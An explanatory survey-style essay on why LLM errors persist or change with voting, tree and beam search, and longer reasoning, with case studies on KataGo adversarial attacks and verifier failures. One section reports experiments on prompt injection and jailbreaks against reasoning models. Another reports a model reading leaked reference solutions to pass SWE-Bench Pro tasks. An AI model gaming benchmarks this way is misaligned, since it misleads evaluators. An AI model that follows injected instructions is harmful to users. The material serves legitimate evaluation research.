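Wrong votes on a question might agree only because the model is more likely to give one wrong answer than any other, or something else might make the votes in a batch depend on one another. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, using data with several batches of votes for each question.

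1. Take a batch in which the most common answer was wrong, and record that answer's share of the votes.
2. Use the other batches for the same question to estimate how often the model is right and how it divides its errors among the wrong answers.
3. Simulate batches of independent votes with those probabilities, and keep the ones in which a wrong answer wins.
4. Divide the winner's average share in the simulated batches by its average share in the real ones.

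A ratio near 1 means independent votes with a fixed preference are enough to produce the observed agreement. For five open-weight models, each tested on GPQA Diamond and AIME, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.06. For the GPT-4.1 family, using the students' data, it was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA Diamond and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. A cruder simulation for the GPT-4.1 family, which spread the wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers, reproduced only 34 to 55 per cent of the agreement.

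The result for the open-weight models is close to what one should expect, because separate calls with the same prompt and settings are independent draws from one distribution. The ratio therefore mostly confirms that the method works, and it also supports the assumption of independent votes behind the voting formulas. The shortfall for GPT-4.1 probably has more to do with how the students collected the data than with the model. If three students' prompts each led the model to settle on a different wrong answer, every batch would be unanimous. But an estimate based on the other two batches would split evenly between two answers, and the simulated winner would average only about 56 per cent of 50 votes.

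Zhang and colleagues found that allowing the preferred wrong answer to vary between batches more than accounted for the gap on AIME. They caution that their data cannot separate the effect of the model family from the effect of how the batches were collected, since every GPT-4.1 batch came from the students and every open-weight batch came from a single fixed procedure. Their method also does not show why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

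### What a repeated error is evidence of

A model that keeps giving an answer marked wrong may have learned something false that it applies reliably. Other possible causes are an ambiguous question, an error in the answer key, an unusually plausible option, and sensitivity to the prompt's wording or the order of the options. Varying the question can help separate these causes. The table shows the results expected from each cause alone.

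| Cause | Reword the question or instructions | Reorder the options | Ask other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Error stays | Error stays | Some are right, unless they share the belief |
| Ambiguous question | Error may go once the wording is clear | Error stays | They may divide between the readings |
| Wrong answer key | "Error" stays | "Error" stays | The best models agree against the key |
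| Tempting option | Error usually stays | Error stays | Many choose the same option |
| Preference for a position | Error usually stays | Choice changes | They may prefer other positions |
| Reaction to wording | Choice changes | Error may stay | Results vary |

If the answer key is wrong, the system has not failed, and if the question is ambiguous, the true objective is unclear. The other four causes produce objective failures, but they need different repairs. A new prompt may fix an error caused by wording, while a false belief requires a better model or access to an outside source.

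Rewording a question leaves many errors in place. Bahuguna reports that a different Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several versions with the same meaning. The models were right about nine times in ten. In 60 per cent of their errors, at least 80 per cent of the versions led to the same answer, and in 77.7 per cent of those cases every version did. Nearly half of all the errors therefore stayed the same in every version. The students' data suggest a similar pattern. On 28 per cent of the GPQA Diamond questions that GPT-4.1 answered, it was confidently wrong for every student who tried, though only two or three students tried each question on average.

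Wording mattered more in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, where GPT-OSS-120B judged coding agents' work and got a fifth of the criteria wrong more often than right. Using nine votes lowered its overall score, which weights met and unmet criteria equally, by 3.6 points, but raised the other five judges' scores by 0.6 to 4.0 points. Telling GPT-OSS-120B to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised its score by 8.5 points, so at least some of its repeated errors came from how it interpreted the instructions. The same change lowered another judge's score by 9.2 points, so stricter wording doesn't help every judge. These experiments used only about 170 coding criteria, so a few decisions could shift the scores noticeably.

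Testing the effect of reordering the options needs a control, because a model may change its answer even when the same question is repeated unchanged. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, presented 1,700 questions with the options in eight different orders, and also eight times in the original order. They tested general language models and "decision models", which give a probability for each option without writing an answer. Twelve of the decision models, built to imitate a commercial one called Jev, chose the same option on all eight identical repeats for 92 to 100 per cent of questions. When the order changed, they lost 23 to 64 per cent of the answers they had initially got right. Repeating the questions in only one order would have made their choices look much more stable than they were.

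Average accuracy hides changes in individual answers because gains and losses cancel. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 right answers and gained 62, and it replaced 52 wrong answers with other wrong ones. Some of those answers would have changed even if the questions had been repeated in the original order. Jev 1.14 got 840 questions wrong in the original order. After the reversal, it got 120 of them right and chose a different wrong option on 176, so it chose the same wrong option again on about 65 per cent. Position alone can't easily explain those repeated errors, which could come from a tempting option, a false belief or a wrong answer key.

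Althoubi reports a much larger effect from an experiment by Ding, in which shuffling the answer options cut majority-vote accuracy from 0.50 to 0.29. Shuffling should not lower average accuracy that much unless the right answers were originally in positions the model tended to choose. None of the models in Song and colleagues' main comparison showed a comparable fall.

**Asking other models** helps most when they disagree. On the coding criteria, the errors of three leading judges overlapped by an average of only 20.6 per cent, so when one judge got a criterion wrong, another could usually get it right. Errors on legal questions were more alike. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time,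 although with only three wrong options some matches would occur by chance. A vote of all 15 scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the vote often failed to select a right answer that was among the candidates.

Models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing a false belief. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly and assigned each a likely cause. Two depended on a document that the prompt did not include, and one on a court ruling too recent for the models to have learned. In two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a specific alternative. One question was ambiguous, and another concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. The answer to another contained the phrase "thirty percent (10%)", an error that experts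 had missed in several rounds of review.

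## Tree and beam search with a learned evaluator

Tree search and beam search often score unfinished answers with a neural network called an evaluator. In a game, it estimates the chance of winning from a position, and in a reasoning problem, the chance that a partial solution is right. The evaluator's mistakes affect both which answers the system generates and which one it returns.

The strongest Go programs use Monte Carlo tree search. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes the most common version, which repeats three steps.

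1. Start at the current position and move down the tree. From each position s, go to the next position s′ with the highest value of Q(s′) + c × √(log n(s)/n(s′)). Q is the average estimate so far, n is the number of visits, and c controls how much the search favours neglected moves.
2. On reaching a new position, record the evaluator's estimate of its value. If the game has ended there, record the true result instead.
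3. Add this value to the average of every position along the path.

When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average. An overrated position raises the average of the moves that lead to it, so the search keeps returning to that position. An underrated position gets few visits, so the search may never find its real value. Tree search can still revisit an underrated position, but beam search permanently discards a low-scoring partial answer.

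Missing candidates and wrong selection are therefore harder to separate than under best-of-N. Suppose a correct solution would score 0.3 after its first step and 0.9 when finished, while the system's output scores 0.6 after its first step and 0.8 when finished. A beam of width one drops the correct solution at the first step. Under Ng's test, this is a search failure because the correct solution has the higher final score. A wider beam could fix it, but so would better scoring of first steps, without any extra search.

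Step 2 also gives games an advantage that most reasoning problems lack. When a search reaches the end of a game, it replaces the evaluator's estimate with the actual result, so a larger budget can correct the scores as well as make the search more thorough.

### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that on an infinite class of game trees, deeper minimax search makes a program's choices more and more random, unless the search reaches the end of the game. In minimax search, a program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, applies its evaluator to the positions there, and works backwards on the assumption that each player makes the best move available. The result was an exception to what almost everyone had concluded by 1980 from experience with game-playing programs, which was that deeper searches led to better moves.

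The simplest of these trees offers two moves at every position. Either one move wins and the other loses, or the player to move has already lost whatever happens. Suppose the evaluator calls each position won or lost and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently. Let s be the chance that the search correctly judges a position with one winning move, and t the chance that it correctly judges a lost one. Both start at 0.9, and each extra level of search changes them as follows:

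new s = 1 − s(1 − t)

new t = s²

The search labels a lost position correctly only if it labels both of the resulting positions correctly, which has probability s². It labels a winnable position as lost if it mislabels the winning move and correctly labels the losing one, which has probability s(1 − t). If the program breaks ties at random, it chooses the right move with probability (s + t)/2. This probability is 0.90 when the program looks one move ahead, 0.77 at four moves, 0.59 at eight and 0.53 at ten, compared with 0.5 for a random choice. As the search gets deeper, the two moves receive the same value more often, so the program has to guess more often.

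Nau noted that chess and checkers did not seem to behave this way. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) later found situations in two chess endgames, the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle in which looking further ahead led to worse decisions. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, the effect was strongest in games with many moves per position and little similarity between neighbouring positions, and with evaluators that give only a few distinct values. In earlier models, correlation between the values of sibling positions could remove the effect.

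Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that Monte Carlo tree search can get worse with a larger budget even if the evaluator is perfect. When c is very large, the search visits good and bad moves about equally and averages everything it finds. Far enough down their artificial game trees, the share of winning positions is almost the same below a good move as below a bad one. The proof needs an extreme c, about 330 or more for a search of 100 positions, but they also observed declines in experiments on a range of artificial games. A tree search's performance can therefore fall as its budget grows because of how it combines estimates, not only because of errors in the estimates.

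### Two attacks on a Go program

A neural network tends to give similar positions similar values, so its errors are rarely independent. This makes the effect Nau described less likely. But if the network misjudges a whole type of position, looking a few moves ahead often leads to more positions of that type.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found two such weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search budget is the number of visits per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits. They trained two opponents to beat KataGo without playing good Go, and both lose to human amateurs.

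The first opponent induced KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules, then passed as well, because two passes in a row end a game of Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search and 15.3 per cent when KataGo used eight visits per move. It could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 or more visits per move.

The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could not change the result, and trained a second opponent against this protected version. The new opponent got KataGo to build a large circular group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured the group. The opponent won all 1,048 games against the protected version when KataGo played without search, and 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Against the original version, it won 97.3 per cent at 4,096 visits, 82 per cent at a million and 72 per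 cent at ten million. At ten million visits, one move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo's evaluator was badly wrong in both cases, so the two weaknesses can't be separated into a search failure and an objective failure just because a little search cured the first. In each of 250 games against the passing opponent, the evaluator put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5 per cent after KataGo's last move, but KataGo won only three. In games against the second opponent, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the group.

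The two weaknesses differ in how far ahead search must look to find the real result. After a premature pass, the opponent's next pass ends the game, so even a shallow search can find it. A circular group may survive for several moves after KataGo's last chance to save it. In a sample of games, it survived an average of 6.4 moves against an earlier opponent, with KataGo using a smaller search, and 8.4 moves against the final opponent, with KataGo using ten million visits. Search has to follow the right line of play that far to reach the capture that shows the evaluator was wrong.

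The opponents also differed in training: the first had trained only against KataGo without search, while the second had trained against KataGo using as many as 131,072 visits per move. The first also planned as if KataGo would not search. When Wang and colleagues let it simulate KataGo's search correctly, its win rate at eight visits rose from 15.3 to 87.8 per cent, although it still fell to 8 per cent at 16 visits. An opponent trained against KataGo with search might have exploited passing at larger budgets.

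The slow decline in the second opponent's win rate has several possible causes. More search may help KataGo evaluate circular groups, but it may also make KataGo less likely to form them, or less predictable to an opponent that simulates it without search. The win rates of 82 per cent at one million visits and 72 per cent at ten million come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3 per cent at 4,096 visits is too large to be explained that way.

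An expert player on the research team chose ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. When the researchers gave it more visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000. These positions came from games against an earlier, weaker opponent. KataGo also lost games to the final opponent while using a million visits, and in five positions from those games even a billion visits did not produce the right move. Extra search therefore corrects some misjudgments, but others persist at any practical budget and need a better evaluator. Because all the positions came from lost games, the counts do not measure how often search fails in general.

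### Retraining the network

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the circular attack to its training. For the second, the researchers alternately trained an opponent and retrained KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. They then trained new opponents against each defended program. The table shows how often the new opponents won.

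| Defended program | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | 59% | 42% |

The vision transformer lost 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. All four of these opponents used some form of the circular attack.

Retraining worked well against known opponents. The opponent that beat the December version in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits won only 3 per cent against the May version. The May version's training had included positions from that opponent's games. Giving the December version 16 times as many visits had only reduced the opponent's win rate to 27 per cent. But retraining did not teach KataGo a general rule about circular groups, since a new opponent beat the May version with a larger group of a different shape.

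Some attacks that worked at one budget failed at a larger one. After KataGo's nine rounds, one opponent won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. An experimenter who stopped at 512 visits would have missed how much search helped.

Extra search makes a Go program stronger, so any opponent's win rate should fall as the program's budget grows. To allow for this, Tseng and colleagues also measured how quickly extra search helped each program beat a copy of itself with a fixed budget. Against the strongest attacks, the program needed more search to win than against its own copy. Comparing the two curves indicates whether search overcomes the weakness as quickly as it improves ordinary play, which the decline alone does not show.

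### Search over reasoning steps

The end of a Go game gives a definite result that can correct the evaluator, but a language model reasoning in ordinary text usually has no equivalent. Unless the system has a proof checker or a test suite, the same kind of network also estimates the quality of the finished solution, so extending a wrong solution may never expose the mistake.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which a model writes independent solutions, using two seven-billion-parameter language models on GSM8K and MATH. The beam search kept b partial solutions, generated eight continuations of each, and used a verifier to choose the best b to extend. The verifier was either a process reward model or an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in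 a correct answer.

The measure was coverage, or average pass@k. On GSM8K, beam search guided by the process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points with one finished solution per problem. It had fallen behind by 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, beam search with the outcome value model lost its lead at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

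Beam search usually improved as the number of solutions grew, but more slowly than repeated sampling. The comparison favours beam search because it matches the number of finished solutions, not the compute. Beam search generated eight continuations for every one it kept, so with equal compute it would presumably have fallen behind sooner. But coverage also favours varied answers, so the results do not show which method would be better in a system that must return a single answer.

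The table gives the percentage-point difference in coverage between beam search and repeated sampling on MATH, for the outcome value model and DeepSeekMath 7B. The last two rows are for versions trained without any problems of the level tested.

| Problems | One solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
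| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Beam search lost most on hard and unfamiliar problems, which are the ones where people most want search to help.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches guided by the outcome value model, which kept eight of 64 partial solutions at each step. They completed each partial solution 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of the failures, the search discarded all its valid partial solutions at some step. In the rest, the generator produced no valid ones at some step. The first figure may be somewhat too high, because a flawed partial solution counts as valid if one completion reaches the right answer by luck.

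They also increased the number of candidates at the first step to 256 while keeping the number selected fixed. The chance that the pool contained a valid candidate kept rising, but the chance that the verifier selected one barely rose, levelled off or fell. This points to the verifier's scoring, rather than a shortage of candidates, as the cause of the failures.

Relying less on the verifier helped. Instead of always keeping the eight highest-scoring partial solutions, Yu and colleagues drew eight at random, weighted towards higher scores. The search then kept a valid partial solution more often in every setting, by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. On MATH, the largest gain came with a temperature of 10. Because the scores estimate probabilities between 0 and 1, that temperature makes the draw almost uniform. Eight nearly random choices were therefore more likely to include a valid partial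 solution than the verifier's top eight, possibly because the top eight resembled one another and shared the same mistake.

A good verifier can support a larger budget. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that an agent's success rate rose from 48.7 to 55.7 per cent on TauBench and from 49.8 to 54.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench when a language model chose its next action from nine candidates, compared with generating only one. By contrast, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* reports that beam search performed worse beyond widths of about three to five on two question sets outside its verifier's training domain, though it tested only 100 questions from each.

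### A formula for the widest useful beam

Dalal and colleagues offer a theory of why a wide beam can hurt. Suppose a step has n candidates, one correct and the others wrong, and the correct one is better by an amount Δ. The score of each is its true quality plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The correct candidate gets one draw of noise, while the best of the n − 1 wrong ones benefits from the luckiest of n − 1 draws. Its score exceeds the true quality of a wrong candidate by about

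σ√(2 log(n − 1))

Search is in danger when this bias exceeds Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the limit

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

If Δ is twice σ, then n̂ = 1 + e², or about 8.4 candidates. In the experiments, a beam of width k generates k² candidates per step, so the widest useful beam is two. If Δ is three times σ, the limit is 91 candidates and the widest useful beam is nine. A moderate improvement in the score allows a much wider search.

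The approximation is rough for small pools. For 15 wrong candidates it gives a bias of 2.33σ, but the average maximum of 15 normal draws is 1.74σ. More seriously, exceeding n̂ does not make search worse than no search. If Δ equals σ, the limit is 2.6 candidates and no beam wider than one should help. But in a pool of 16 with one correct candidate, the highest-scoring candidate is right 26 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a random choice.

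This holds for any pool under the same assumptions. If Δ were zero, each of the n candidates would have a 1/n chance of scoring highest, and making the correct one better can only raise its chance. The theory's limit marks where the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the correct one, not where selection does worse than a random draw.

Assuming exactly one correct candidate also makes larger pools look worse than they are. Dalal and colleagues present this as a worst case, in which every extra candidate is wrong. More samples usually bring more correct candidates too, and these also benefit from lucky noise. If a tenth of the candidates are correct, the same approximation gives a bias towards the wrong ones of 0.85σ with 100 candidates and 0.55σ with 10,000. The bias shrinks as the pool grows, which is consistent with the earlier result that independent normal noise alone never makes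 a best-of-N curve turn down.

The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful. Dalal and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the model samples and scores each candidate separately. But candidates that continue the same partial solution share most of their text, so an error in scoring that text affects them all. Errors shared by all candidates cancel out when the search compares them. If three quarters of the noise variance is shared by all candidates, the effective σ is halved, and for Δ = σ the limit rises from 2.6 to 8.4 candidates. Errors shared only by wrong candidates, such as inflated scores for fluent but mistaken steps, do not cancel and can make search harmful.

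If the losses measured with perplexity are real, they suggest that the score systematically favors worse steps and isn't just noisy. The experiments don't test the formula's numbers, because the researchers never measured Δ or σ and inferred the widest useful beam from the accuracy results.

Dalal and colleagues also looked at individual selections in high-school biology. In 25 cases where a single sample was right and a beam of width four was wrong, the wrong solution had the better perplexity score. This is weak evidence, because a wider search tends to find higher scores whether or not its answer is better. In 44.3 per cent of 2,770 selections, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1. They take this as a sign that the score can't be used to tell good candidates from bad, but two equally good candidates would also score about the same.

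### Varying the budget under two scores

The experiment is more convincing than the formula because it used a crossed design. The researchers tested every budget with each of two scores and kept the questions, language models and search algorithm the same for both. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
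| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

At width one there is only one candidate per step, so the score can't affect the choice and the two rows for each model should agree. They differ by at most 0.5 points, which suggests that nothing else changed between the two halves of the experiment.

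Going from width one to width four changes Llama's average by 6.2 points with one score and −5.4 points with the other. The difference, 11.6 points, measures the effect of the score on the curve. It is 12.8 points for Mistral and 3.3 for Qwen. If the four averages used for each model are treated as independent, the differences for Llama and Mistral are more than twice their standard errors, but Qwen's could be chance.

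If an experimenter tests only one score, a falling curve could have other explanations, such as prompts that break at larger widths or errors in the answer key. When two scores are tested, faults like these should affect both curves, so a difference between the curves points to the score as the cause. Translation researchers used the same reasoning when they compared raw and length-normalised probability at several beam widths.

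An experimenter could get a second score without a second model by corrupting the first score by known amounts, then seeing how the budget curve changes. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* includes a test with deliberately corrupted verifier scores. The second score could also come from an oracle that recognises valid partial solutions. If accuracy rises with the budget under the oracle but not under the learned score, the learned score is at fault. If accuracy stays low under both, the model probably isn't proposing good steps. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes a persistent gap between learned process reward models and oracle verifiers.

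In best-of-N, both scores can rank the same pool of answers. In beam search, each score leads the model to write different continuations, so the comparison measures the score's effect on both what the model generates and what the system selects. The Go experiments have a similar limitation. Comparing the December and May versions of KataGo at the same number of visits shows the effect of retraining, but retraining changed both the network's suggested moves and its estimates of the chance of winning. To isolate the evaluator's effect, an experimenter would have to combine the old move suggestions with the new estimates and vary the number of visits again.

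## Failures that shrink, persist or grow with longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes one long chain of thought without a separate evaluator, so an experimenter cannot swap in a better score as Dalal and colleagues did with beam search. The experimenter can instead lengthen the model's reasoning and grade its answers. Many recent experiments do this using providers' effort settings.

With current models, failures usually shrink. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on companies' data work, reports these mean scores on 210 tasks.

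| Model | Low effort | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | not offered |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained six points from low to medium effort and another 26 above medium, so an experiment that stopped at medium would have missed most of the gain. How much longer reasoning helps also depends on the model. In a preregistered test on 66 tasks of scientific judgement, *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) found that the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, and Qwen3.8 scored low despite reasoning at length.

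As with voting, a rising average can hide losses on individual tasks. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at several effort levels. When they raised GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort on TerminalBench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. But they ran each task only once per level, and in a follow-up with four runs per task, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

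Sun and colleagues' other finding is more serious for anyone interpreting a budget curve. Some failures that seemed to shrink with longer reasoning did so because the model looked up the answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, the software history supplied with a task can contain the reference solution. GPT-5.6-sol read that solution on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at extra-high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent.

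### Clear rules and disputed rules

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps a model keep to its rules while someone tries to manipulate it. The tests mostly used OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, which had no special training to resist the manipulation.

Some tasks had unambiguous rules. In one, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage of text, and the manipulation succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong number, such as 42. In another, the model read a web page to answer a question, and the manipulation succeeded if the model printed a certain word. On tasks like these, manipulations usually succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. A few of the strongest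 manipulations still worked well at the longest reasoning tested.

Some of the curves rose before they fell. For example, when the manipulator wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the manipulation failed at very small budgets, succeeded more often with somewhat more reasoning, and failed again with still more. Zaremba and colleagues think that with very little reasoning the model could not carry out the manipulator's instruction. An experiment limited to small budgets would have suggested that reasoning made the model easier to manipulate.

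The results were different for OpenAI's policies on harmful content, which are harder to apply. In one set of experiments, an automated adversary succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policy. Much of the requested information has both harmless and harmful uses, so the policy may allow a reply that the grader counts as a violation. Even human evaluators often disagreed about such replies.

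They compare the model to a judge and its rules to the law. More time to deliberate can help a judge apply a law correctly, but it does not close a loophole in the law. Similarly, if a rule is clear and the model breaks it only when it reasons briefly, the model has not yet worked out what the rule requires, which resembles a search failure. If the policy allows something that people wanted the model to refuse, reasoning longer only helps the model apply the wrong policy more faithfully, which resembles an objective failure.

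The curve could also be flat because the policy is right and the grader is too strict, in which case the model has not failed. Zaremba and colleagues based their account on reading samples of the replies, and the success rates alone can't show whether the policy or the grader is at fault. A more direct test would be to make the disputed rules precise, change nothing else, and check whether longer reasoning begins to help.

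Another of their experiments comes close to this. They selected 60 harmful requests that violated OpenAI's policies and scored the replies with the same automated grader. This time the model's resistance improved almost steadily with longer reasoning. The manipulations were different too, so the clearer violations may not be the only reason for the different result.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. The researchers then tried the successful prompts at the other levels. Of 80 prompts, 36 per cent worked at the lowest level and 19 per cent at the highest. This second comparison probably makes the highest level look more resistant than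 it is, because the prompts tried there had worked only at lower levels, while those tried at the lowest level had all worked at higher ones.

### Failures that depend on training

On one set of manipulated images, the largest reasoning budget that Zaremba and colleagues tested lowered the rate of wrong labels only from 46 to 39 per cent. Ambiguous rules cannot explain why reasoning helped so little, since a picture of a weevil has a definite correct label. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra compute protects a model more when the components of the manipulated input are better represented in its training data. If a model cannot interpret an altered image, longer reasoning helps little, even when its instructions are clear.

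McDonald and colleagues tested this with InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a reasoning model that reads images. Longer reasoning made the original model only slightly more resistant to altered images. After they retrained the part that processes images to withstand such alterations, the same increase in reasoning helped significantly more. In one example, the weevil's characteristic snout came up 28 times in the retrained model's reasoning. It came up four times in the original model's reasoning, which concluded that the snout was absent, and that model gave the wrong label.

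Another experiment tested the effect of telling three related models, with low, medium and high resistance to altered images, to disregard any text in the picture. The score was how improbable an unwanted reply remained after the image had been altered to produce it, so higher scores meant more resistance. The instruction raised the most resistant model's score from 12.4 to 21.1, barely changed the middle one's (7.0 to 7.2) and lowered the least resistant one's. These figures average only two runs. The experiment also added an instruction instead of more reasoning, so it is better evidence for the role of training than for the role of reasoning length.

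Both accounts can be right because they explain different failures. Someone has to clarify an ambiguous rule. But when a model misreads its input, the rule may be sound, and the failure is closer to a proposal limit, which calls for a better model or better training.

Some current models have the same difficulty with ordinary images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 85 visual questions. Raising its reasoning effort from none to extra-high multiplied the cost per question nearly a hundredfold but increased accuracy only from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent. Another model, Fable 5, was no more accurate at 31 times the cost. The paper concludes that the models have enough reasoning steps but fail to extract the right evidence from the image.

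When more reasoning doesn't improve one model's performance on a task, a newer model may still succeed. In the maze study *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 12 mazes without reasoning, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium effort. On the 16 hardest mazes, it solved 13 at both low and medium effort, while GPT-5.5 solved all 16 at medium effort. The difference is only three mazes, and higher effort might have helped GPT-5.4 too, but we would expect this pattern if GPT-5.4 lacked an ability that GPT-5.5 had.

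### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. Models stayed highly accurate at every reasoning length on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, so the researchers built new tasks, mainly of three kinds, to bring out the decline. Their results therefore show that such failures exist but not how common they are in normal use.

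- **Counting with distractors.** A question says, for example, "You have an apple and an orange", adds up to five irrelevant statements about probability or snippets of computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two.
- **Predicting grades.** The model predicts a student's grade from habits such as hours of study, sleep and stress, using the records of 500 students.
- **Logic puzzles.** The model uses a list of clues to work out which person has which properties, on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8.

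The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they gave most models a maximum number of reasoning tokens and a phrase such as "think harder", and used the built-in effort settings for OpenAI's models. In the natural set-up, they did not mention length in the prompt. They collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank. The table shows the trend as reasoning got longer, with the controlled result first.

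| Task | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | worse / worse | stable / slightly worse | stable / much worse |
| Counting, code distractors | worse / worse | better / mixed | stable / stable |
| Grades, no examples given | worse / unclear | unclear / stable | worse / unclear |
| Logic puzzles | up, down, up / worse | unclear / worse | unclear / worse |

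Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 with mathematical distractors, and to about 80 with code distractors. DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop. On questions with five distractors, its accuracy was 70 per cent for its shortest answers and 30 per cent for its longest.

The declines seem to have different causes. The decline in predicting grades looks most like the result of a faulty objective. Of all the students' habits, hours of study correlated most strongly with their real grades (0.73), and Opus 4 relied on them heavily when it answered without reasoning. As it reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress. Giving the model eight or sixteen examples of students with their grades largely corrected this at every reasoning length. The examples gave it better evidence of what predicts a grade, so the problem was probably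 the standard it had been using, not the amount of reasoning.

Models make a similar mistake when a trivial question resembles a famous puzzle. One question begins like the birthday paradox, with the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models applied the paradox's complicated solution. In the controlled set-up, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3, and the researchers think this is because the distractors made the paradox harder to recognise. More reasoning will not correct this mistake, because the model is answering the wrong question.

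The failures on logic puzzles look more like lost focus. In the shortest solutions, the models worked through the clues systematically. In the longest, they often tried one arrangement after another and doubted deductions they had already made. Nothing suggests that they misunderstood what would count as a solution.

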